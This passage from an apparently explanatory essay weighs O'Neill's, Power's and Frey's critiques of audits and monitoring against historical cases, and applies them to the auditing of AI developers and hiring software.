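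She was also sceptical of transparency, because publishing more information does not help people who cannot assess it, and officials who know that everything will become public may write less honestly. She saw deception as the main threat to trust, and thought that releasing a large number of documents could hide it as well as expose it. An AI developer could publish hundreds of pages of test results without helping a hospital manager choose a chatbot.

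The case of Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, is a strong reply to the complaint about crude indicators. His patients liked and trusted him and his colleagues respected him, but a public inquiry concluded in 2002 that he had murdered 215 of his patients. Statisticians later showed that routine monitoring of death rates could have identified him as a concern years before his arrest. A death rate is a poor summary of a doctor's work, and doctors with many elderly patients could fairly resent being judged by it, but it can still be a good reason to investigate.

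O'Neill wants professionals to be checked through what she calls intelligent accountability. People with enough time and experience examine the evidence and report their own judgment, while the institution keeps some freedom to run itself. METR's inquiry at OpenAI was closer to this than a pass mark would have been, but OpenAI controlled the inquiry's scope, and O'Neill requires examiners to be independent.

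In later talks, O'Neill added that organisations should give people usable evidence and make themselves vulnerable if they fail. A shop that takes back goods without argument does both. A bank could do the same by promising a fixed payment to any applicant its software wrongly refused, as judged by an outside reviewer. Applicants would not need to understand the software to see that its mistakes could cost the bank money.

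Expert judgment varies from one evaluator to another, however. New York's restaurant inspectors disagreed even with detailed rules to follow, and AI evaluators with wide discretion would probably disagree more. Simple measures are easier to compare but also easier to game, so a regulator may need both simple measures and expert judgment.

### Power on audits as rituals

Michael Power, an accounting scholar, made a different objection in *The Audit Society* (1997), after watching auditing spread from company accounts to British hospitals, universities and environmental management. Auditors seldom have the time or knowledge to judge the work itself, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it. The organisation responds by producing records that an auditor can check.

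Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. An organisation may set up a department to satisfy the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, or its staff may start spending their time on whatever leaves a good record. In both cases the audit reassures outsiders without giving them much information. Auditing survives its failures because after a scandal people usually blame the particular auditor and call for more audits.

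The Peanut Corporation of America closely fits the first pattern, because it cleaned its plant for the annual visit. Developers could abuse the Illinois law on frontier AI in the same way. A developer could employ a team to show that it had followed every step of its safety framework, while its engineers released models on the schedule they would have kept anyway.

But Power interprets how auditing spread and does not measure how often audits are empty, as the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Those auditors hid most violations under the old system, much as Power would expect, but reported far more honestly once a central fund paid them and others rechecked their readings. An audit need not be a ritual if it examines the thing that matters, someone rechecks the result, and a bad result has consequences. An AI auditor who tests a developer's alarms examines the control itself,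 and paperwork cannot make the alarms work better.

### Frey on crowding out good conduct

The economist Bruno Frey challenged Hume's maxim in a 1997 article, *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues*, arguing that monitoring can create some of the dishonesty it is meant to prevent. In his account, many people behave well out of conviction. If the rules treat them as knaves, they conclude that nobody values their conviction, and they may do only what the rules enforce.

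Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested a version of this question in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. One player had 120 points and could give some to a partner, who received double the amount. The partner could require a minimum or leave the choice free. Players gave 17.5 points on average when partners required at least 10, and 23 when the choice was free. In later repetitions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found a much smaller negative effect of control, so the effect seems to be real but unreliable.

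Moderate enforcement may be worse than either weak or strong enforcement. In a laboratory experiment, Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2001) found that people kept their agreements least often when enforcement was moderate. With weak enforcement, people dealt only with partners they had reason to trust, which rewarded honesty. Moderate enforcement made them less careful about their partners without making cheating unprofitable. A small fine for failing to audit hiring software could have a similar effect if applicants assumed that the city was protecting them.

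Frey partly answered this himself in an earlier article, from 1993, which argued that monitoring does the most damage in personal relationships, where it signals that one person has stopped trusting another. In impersonal relationships, its disciplining effect tends to outweigh that damage. For example, a health inspector who visits every kitchen doesn't imply distrust of any particular cook. How inspectors behave still matters, as Braithwaite and Makkai found in Australian nursing homes, where compliance improved after managers felt trusted.

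The experiments also measure average generosity, while safety often depends on the worst case. The minimum in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment reduced the average gift, but it also ensured that everyone gave something. If inspection made most dairies slightly less conscientious but stopped a few from adding melamine to milk, parents would gladly accept that trade.

Frey's warning applies more directly to people inside a company than to the company itself. Many AI safety researchers look for dangers that no law mentions, because they think the work is important. If outside audits turned their job into collecting evidence for a checklist, a developer could pass every audit and still get worse at finding new dangers. Auditors could reduce that risk by asking the researchers what worries them most and checking whether managers had listened.
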